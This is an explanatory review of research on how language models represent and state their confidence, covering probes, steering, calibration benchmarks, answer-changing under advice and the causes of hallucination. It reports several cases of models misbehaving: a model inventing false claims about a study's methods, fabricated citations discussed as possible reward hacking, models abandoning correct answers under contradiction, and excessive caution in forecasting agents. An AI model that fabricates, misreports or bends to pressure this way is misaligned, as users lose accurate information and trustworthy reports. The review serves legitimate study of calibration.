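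Kumaran and colleagues argue that the improvement requires a second-order evaluation. Gemma had originally given its most probable answer, so new random sampling can't explain the better one it gave later. However, the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers were often long and included some reasoning. Part of the gain may come from generating more tokens.

They also argue that a purely first-order system can't detect an error, because it always chooses the answer it considers most likely. This is true if detecting an error means preferring a different answer. But a model that gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 could infer from that number alone that the answer is probably wrong.

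The better evidence for a separate evaluation comes from Gemma's wrong answers. Among these, the confidence Gemma had stated earlier helped predict which answers it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but token probability did not (AUROC 0.481). The evaluation behind Gemma's stated confidence therefore also seems to contribute to whether it later rejects an answer.

A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted almost perfectly whether Gemma would say its answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.986. That score doesn't measure how well the probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Gemma accepts 68% of its wrong answers, so a probe that predicted every verdict correctly would accept those answers too. When the researchers used the probe to predict which of the changed answers would turn out right, its AUROC was only 0.614. Stated confidence and the other outputs they tried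 predicted this at close to chance.

Patching again showed that the line break can affect the verdict. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of it. But disrupting the line break alone had no effect. The last token of the answer seems to carry much the same information, since disrupting both impaired this ability more than disrupting the last token alone. Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

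### Is this introspection?

Steering Gemma's internal state changes the confidence it reports in a consistent way, so the report depends at least partly on something internal. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in a stronger sense. They relate the result to Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which they cite as evidence that models have some introspective awareness.

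However, the evaluation may not be specific to the model's own answers. In these experiments, Gemma processed its earlier answer as part of a new prompt. Its hidden state at the line break depended only on that text, so it would have been the same if someone else had written the answer.

Another test by Kumaran and colleagues supports this view. They gave Gemma plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o and presented them as a candidate's answers. Gemma told these apart from correct answers better than it told its own wrong answers from its right ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same with answers from smaller models. One would expect this result if a model evaluates answers using much the same knowledge that produced its errors.

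### An independent study of stated confidence

All three studies come from the developer of Gemma and mostly concern short factual answers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied stated confidence independently at the University of Pennsylvania. They used base and assistant versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Unlike the other three studies, theirs asked models to state their confidence before answering.

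They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, both worked fairly well on new questions: the first explained 55% of the variance and the second 85%. But the two probes used almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.04 in every layer.

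Two probes can use different directions even when the quantities they predict are related, because there are often several ways to read the same information from a hidden state. So Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. These groups overlapped barely more than random groups would, which makes it more likely that the model really does encode the two quantities separately.

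Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects what the models report. On mathematics problems, the average stated confidence of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 45%, and steering moved it as low as 18% and as high as 86%. Directions from the base models also changed the confidence of the assistant versions, so post-training had evidently not removed them.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to estimate how confident a model should be on each question, and steered its stated confidence towards that value. The ECE on mathematics problems, in percentage points, fell considerably:

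| Model | Unaltered stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The hidden states therefore contained the information needed for a much better calibrated report, but the models did not use it well, which Miao and Ungar call a "readout failure". The fix depended on researchers training the probe on graded answers and fitting the steering strengths on additional questions.

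This is compatible with the Gemma results, because a stated confidence can come from a real internal variable that predicts accuracy poorly. Lu similarly found, using correctness probes, that a model's judgment of its answer was separate from whether the answer was right. The studies disagree more about how good the internal evaluation is. Gemma's was moderately informative once it had an answer to assess, whereas the smaller models in the Pennsylvania study had only the question.

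Miao and Ungar report that a model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy are less aligned when it solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same response. When Qwen only rated its confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states before the model had written anything, so the effect can't come from reasoning that had not happened yet. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to change how the model represented its confidence.

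### Do reasoning models backtrack when their confidence is low?

Reasoning models can act on low confidence without declining to answer, by checking a step or abandoning an approach. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to use, partway through their reasoning, the kind of error signal found in Gemma. They cite Ward and colleagues (2025), who argue that training for reasoning repurposes representations already present in base models. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiments on Gemma did not test it, because the model gave short answers and was explicitly asked once to check each one.

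Some evidence suggests that confidence builds up during reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their first study with Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Its hidden states predicted its eventual stated confidence increasingly well through to the end of the reasoning. Patching and swapping the hidden state at the line break after the final answer changed the rating, as in Gemma. Replacing it with an average did not, probably because the reasoning contained the same information in many other places. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to study.

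*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, can change a reasoning model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisively it words its answers. A reader could therefore take a firm conclusion after a long chain of reasoning as a sign of confidence that the model doesn't have.

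Researchers could test whether low confidence causes backtracking by steering a model's confidence down after an intermediate answer and counting how often the model then reconsiders. They would also need to check that it reconsiders wrong answers more often than right ones, because steering might just make it write "wait" everywhere. Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether models use confidence when they backtrack, and add that steering may be harder to apply when uncertainty is spread over a long text.

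The early-stopping experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that these models could use their internal confidence more efficiently, even if it already influences when they reconsider.

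## How well does the confidence that current models state match their accuracy?

Most users see only a model's answer and, if they ask, its stated confidence, not its token probabilities or hidden states. Studies from 2026 found that some recent models state confidence close to their accuracy on some tests. Other models are far too confident, and the same model can look well calibrated on one test and overconfident on another.

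### Ways of asking

The simplest way to measure a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for their confidence. It told them that 100 means completely certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

Another way to ask a model for its confidence is to offer a choice of words. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used seven classes from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to evenly spaced numbers, so that "high" counted as 0.83. The conversion affects the result, because a model whose "high" answers are right 70% of the time looks overconfident on this scale but would look well calibrated if "high" counted as 0.70.

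Researchers can also ask a model for a probability for every option, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which makes the model divide its confidence among the options. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked about four options one at a time, the probabilities added up to more than 100% on average with every method they tried, although only one option could be right.

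Users most often see a model's stated confidence as hedged prose, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain", which is also the hardest form to score. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" from their analysis because they had not planned how to score them.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence that models state. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three older models to answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes about these groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have no standard wording for the request.

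### An early disagreement over whether asking works

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise three early studies. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed that a model could learn through further training to state probabilities that correlated well with its accuracy. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking assistants how confident they were gave better calibrated estimates than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence tended to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

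The last two findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, which post-training often distorts, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with accuracy. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high.

Whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are better calibrated depends on the set-up. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about an answer, was better calibrated than a stated number for all six assistants they tested. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the probability of the answer token, but their models reasoned in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the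 token C is close to 1, however doubtful the reasoning was.

### Fifteen models and 200 questions

Confidence Bench, from July 2026, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers keep its 200 questions private. The questions fall into four equal groups. One covers physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another requires exact arithmetic. A third requires particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The answers in the last group are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

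Each model answered every question three times. These are some of the results, with one human volunteer for comparison. The fourth column, which is not from the paper, gives the approximate Brier score a model would have got by stating its overall success rate as its confidence every time.

| Model | Right | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
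| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, which by itself lowers the score. Measured against the fourth column, Claude's stated confidence was more informative than Gemini's. The volunteer's was more informative still, but this was only one person, with internet access and a minute per question.

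ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five of the 15 models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline of 0.1875. This sounds worse than it is. The baseline is the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%, which is easy to calibrate. A model that gets 69% right and always states 69% would score about 0.21 and also fail to beat the baseline, though it would be perfectly calibrated and far more useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly by either standard. Nearly all its stated numbers were close to 25 or above 80, and the high ones were often wrong.

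Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups of questions. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. Some of the options may have been easier to guess than intended. The prompt also told the models that 25 means guessing, which probably encouraged them to pick that number whenever they had no direct knowledge.

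FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* also describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, and suggests that training against overconfidence could plausibly have caused it.

### Answers from a folder of documents

The questions in Confidence Bench are short and have lettered options. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, tested newer models on 41 questions closer to office work, all about an invented collection of finance documents. For example, to say whether a fund may buy more of a bond, a model might have to find the investment rules in force on a certain date, the clause that limits large holdings, and the fund's current value.

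The models searched the documents with software tools. They then gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had relied on. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model worked on every question three times in each condition. Averaging over all the answers with a stated number gives these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5:

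| Model | Folder | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Irrelevant documents added | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Irrelevant documents added | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was almost useless for finding its errors. When given only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Across both conditions, the answers with at least 90% stated confidence averaged about 98% confidence and were right about 82% of the time.

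Fable 5 used more of the scale, and its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy, but not at every level. When it stated a confidence in the eighties, it was right only 65% of the time in both conditions. Its overall overconfidence grew from about 2 to 8 percentage points when the folder contained irrelevant documents.

The grading somewhat overstates these gaps. Sánchez later audited the automatic grader and found that it had marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting the simplest variants changed the grades of 46 answers, about 3% of the total from all six models in the study. Most of GPT-5.6-sol's gap would remain unless it gave most of those 46 answers.

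A broader conclusion depends more on the grader. In the condition with irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. The test is also small, and Sánchez declines to rank the models by accuracy because most of the differences could be due to chance.

### Why the same model can look calibrated and overconfident

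Sánchez also gave most of these models a much easier quiz on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. On this test alone, it would seem almost perfectly calibrated, but it also stated about 98% on the harder test, where it was less accurate. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol on the chart quiz but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%, so it was underconfident.

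People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. In a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models. Across all their tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy was 79%. But the models were mostly underconfident on school-level science and reading questions, and overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 58.6% of the time.

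Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built one in which difficulty could change by itself. They told a model a person's sex and a minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at which the person died. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess k and margin r:

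P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached the minimum age survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. No grader is needed, and one guess can have four levels of difficulty.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

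Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of each model's overconfidence against difficulty. Because the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, this slope shows how much their stated confidence responds to difficulty. If a model always stated the same confidence, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for every point of added difficulty, a slope of 1. If its confidence fell by exactly as much as difficulty rose, the slope would be 0. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence took on almost the same value regardless of difficulty. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

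The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. They also gave more precise numbers. About 61% of their stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the other models. This doesn't prove that reasoning caused the better calibration, because the two groups also differ in size and age.

Confidence Bench offers a cleaner comparison with GPT-5, because it ran the same model at three levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy was between 75% and 77% at every level, but the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. The score at high effort was 0.121, and the difference from standard effort is within the variation between runs. Some reasoning therefore seems to help a model judge its answers, but going from standard to high effort did not help further.

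The hard-easy effect also helps explain the most extreme overconfidence described so far, where a model predicted it would solve 62% of unsolved conjectures but solved 10%. Those conjectures were much harder than any of the problems in these tests.

Part of this effect is statistical. If stated confidence is a noisy indication of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy from one test to another, so the model will appear overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A single figure for a model's overconfidence is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on the same questions.

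Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on whether it is asked before or after a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared older chatbots with people, and two of its studies included the Claude model Sonnet. Sonnet was underconfident in both studies when it predicted its performance before the task. When it judged its performance afterwards, it was underconfident in one study and overconfident in the other.

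### More confidence in an answer that appears as the model's own

Assistants state higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed this in June 2026 by placing the same possible answer to a question in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asking the assistant how likely it was to be correct.

On MMLU, they did this for all four options of each question, including ones the model would never have chosen. The answers in the two conditions were therefore identical, and equally often right. Any difference in confidence has to come from how the conversation presents the answer. (For the stated number, the request also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which is part of the same manipulation.)

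The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared as the assistant's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

| Test | P(True) | Stated number | Verbal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
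| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU with options | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varied between models. For the stated number on MMLU with options, it was 32 points for Gemma 3 27B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, would instead predict higher confidence in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly assumes it had a reason to give any answer that appears in its own message. The experiment shows the effect but does not test this explanation.

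They propose showing the model its answer as if the user had written it, which requires no training. This reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence number on MMLU by 0.18 on average. That figure overstates the benefit, because three of every four answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have reduced the error. But calibration also improved on the tests without answer options, by 0.15 on MMLU and 0.08 on school mathematics. The remedy would be less suitable for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which was already underconfident in Confidence Bench.

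The same study used the probabilities of the answer options to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. Post-training raised the average ECE on MMLU by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added less than 3. The format therefore makes overconfidence worse, but most of it comes from post-training.

### Resistant to changing an answer, but too easily swayed

Users often find that a chatbot defends a wrong answer, or drops a right one as soon as they object. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both behaviors. It is a preprint of a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues, 2026). The study measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, corrected by temperature scaling,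 and did not ask the models to state their confidence.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B. It first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then showed it another model's answer and stated accuracy, and it chose again. The researchers invented the other model, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They either left Gemma's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

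When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model changed its answer in 39% of cases if the first answer was shown and in 85% if it was hidden. Showing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21, even when the second prompt contained no new information. This fits the finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer it was shown in about 75% of those cases, compared with 9% when it was shown its real answer, so it was not simply copying.

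To test whether Gemma gave the advice the right weight, the researchers compared it with Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, its confidence should become

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If the model's confidence is 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, this gives 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. In this example, that would lower the model's confidence to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Gemma's response to advice that agreed with it was close to the rule, at 1.1 times the correct size.

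Under the rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds, again with its first answer hidden, were much higher:

| Adviser's accuracy | Switch if confidence is below, by Bayes' rule | Gemma switched in most cases below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where Gemma abandoned most answers in which its confidence was below 0.77, even though the adviser was right only half the time. On a question with two options, such an adviser provides no information, and the prompt stated that 50% was chance.

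Kumaran and colleagues also found the preference for a visible answer in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They found the overreaction to contradiction in the first two, but could not check for it in o1-preview because OpenAI does not release that model's scores. These models are now old. The researchers also presented the advice as coming from a model with a stated accuracy, so the results may not apply exactly when a user just asks "Are you sure?"

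A model changing its answer is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Confidence measured late in a conversation also partly reflects the conversation's content.

### Declining instead of stating a number

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' October 2026 update, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

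Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of questions wrong and declined or partially answered about 9%. On that assumption, it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. The lowest is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, so a current model can decline most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. But the rate doesn't measure how many questions a model declined but could have answered correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

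If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, declining to answer when confidence is low also withholds many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results on factual questions and finds that the AUROC, which measures this separation, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its correct answers. The paper also finds that most leading models rarely decline to answer.

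Developers tend to publish error rates instead of measures of calibration, and the published rates can change. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate listed for Astra was 4.2% in the early versions and 2% a few hours later, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Even if the 2% rate were stable, a user could not learn from it whether the model had sounded unsure when it was wrong.

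### What readers take from the wording

When a model gives no number, readers have to judge its confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues studied how well people do this. They showed participants answers with explanations from three models and compared the participants' confidence in each answer with the model's own.

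When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey. Both gaps became much smaller when the researchers chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence. People were still generally less well calibrated than the models, but they responded to wording that reflected the models' confidence.

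The remedy works only as well as the confidence numbers used to word the explanations. If it had used the numbers GPT-5.6-sol stated in the document test, nearly every explanation would have sounded certain, including those for the 17% to 21% of answers that the grader marked wrong.

A uniform tone can also hide differences in accuracy within a single reply. Sánchez reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping with the paper about the document test, presented accurate tables of results alongside three false claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed the errors only because the claims were inconsistent with the study's design. When challenged with the source documents, the model acknowledged that the tables were real and that it had made up the claims.

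## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know, and can training change that?

Some current models decline to answer most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, but most leading models rarely decline. Researchers have traced guessing to every stage of model development. A base model produces plausible text even when it lacks the facts, post-training uses examples and ratings that favour confident answers, and developers compare the finished models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

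### Facts that appear only once

Suppose someone posts online that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nothing else a model has learned can tell it whether this is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this example to explain why a base model that predicts text well must make up some facts, even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument goes like this:

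1. Take all the facts of one kind in the training text, such as what people had for lunch, and find the share that appear exactly once. Suppose it is half.
2. This share is a good estimate of how often the next such post will contain a fact that is not in the training text. (The estimate goes back to Alan Turing.)
3. A model that matches the frequencies in real text will therefore write about an unseen lunch roughly half the time.
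4. The model can't tell which of the unseen lunches took place. Far more of them did not, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". For questions with a single arbitrary answer, they proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If a model trains on a billion birthday statements and 20% of them are about people who appear only once, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005 − δ, or about 0.19 − δ. A well-calibrated base model should therefore give a false birthday at least about 19% of the time.

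Calibration here means that the total probability a model gives to its more likely texts matches how often those texts occur. A model that gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365 for a stranger's birthday is calibrated in this sense, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Its probabilities would also show that it doesn't know the date. The theorem limits what a base model can write, but it does not rule out an internal signal that a statement is a guess. Kalai and Vempala describe the evidence for such signals as consistent with their result.

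The original proof assumes that documents are independent and true, that each contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without an assumption like the last one, the bound becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough. The other simplifications are less worrying, because errors in the training text would probably make a model less accurate.

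The bound doesn't explain every hallucination. It doesn't apply to facts that the training text repeats, such as capital cities, or to arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala also expect most publications to appear several times, for example on their authors' web pages and in indexes, so the bound doesn't require models to invent references, although they are notorious for doing so. They may do this because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, or because developers teach models to supply references whether or not they have them.

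### Confident examples and confident raters

In post-training, a model learns from example answers, most of which sound certain. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy used this to explain why an old model confidently described a person he had made up.

The main problem with such examples is that they reflect what their writer knows. A labeller can look up the year a village was founded and write an accurate example. But if the model has learned nothing about the village, the example trains it to state a year it can't recall, and it most easily learns to produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which training on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate but later raised it.

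Human ratings could add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. A rater who doesn't check the facts can only reward a model for seeming right. But training on human ratings has also reduced hallucination overall.

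Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this effect in made-up references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to capture. An invented source looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some obscure ones, and some none.

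Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the base models, and the two effects differed by about 48 percentage points. A control prompt that only asked for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the models weren't inventing sources just because they wrote more.

However, post-training did not raise fabrication most on the questions where inventing a source is most tempting. Naboulsi had predicted that it would, and that pattern would have been the clearest evidence that rewards were responsible. A model that had simply learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request. Naboulsi also built a scoring model based only on surface features of citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.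 This shows that a careless grader would reward the behaviour, but not that the developers' reward models did. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

### Why guessing wins on most tests

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. On a test of 100 questions where the model is certain of 60 answers and 30% confident in each of the others, it would get about 72 right and 28 wrong by guessing. If it declined whenever it was unsure, it would get 60 right and none wrong, but it would rank lower on accuracy.

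To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a probability p of being right, a guess is then worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For the model with a 30% chance of being right, it gives:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
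|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Guess |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.40 | Decline |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | Decline |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.00 | Decline |

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer with false details.

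A revised version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report an experiment with four leading models of the time and 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. They added a simple check, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply roughly these percentages:

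| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would therefore leave it out.

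The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. With a one-point penalty for errors, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models therefore guessed less, or at least more selectively, when the question stated the penalty. But when an error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

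When the rule was stated, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the rule gives developers a consistent reason to adopt such methods. The result at zero penalty is less convincing because the researchers changed the check for that case. The model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the gain came from a second attempt and not from admitting uncertainty.

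The arithmetic shows that accuracy scoring favours guessing, and the experiment shows that it can favour the less reliable of two systems. Neither shows how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise these scores. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model under different scoring rules.

### Is guessing built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer has to produce some continuation, so it never chooses whether to answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect only how common a pattern is in text, and it has no internal representation of what it knows. They conclude that better rewards would change the style of its answers but not the cause of hallucination. They recommend an external program that checks each claim against a structured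 store of facts and blocks the ones it can't confirm.

The point about continuations is weak, since "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it, but only as another pattern that the context triggers. That would be enough if the trigger reliably indicated missing knowledge. Whether models have such an indicator is an empirical question, and the evidence from probes and steering is against flatly denying that they do. The denial also doesn't follow from training on text alone, for the same reason that Karpathy's claim didn't.

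Their stronger point is that a claim can be common and still be false. Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty won't help with a misconception if the model has no internal sign of doubt about it. An external check could catch the misconception, but only if the relevant fact is in its store.

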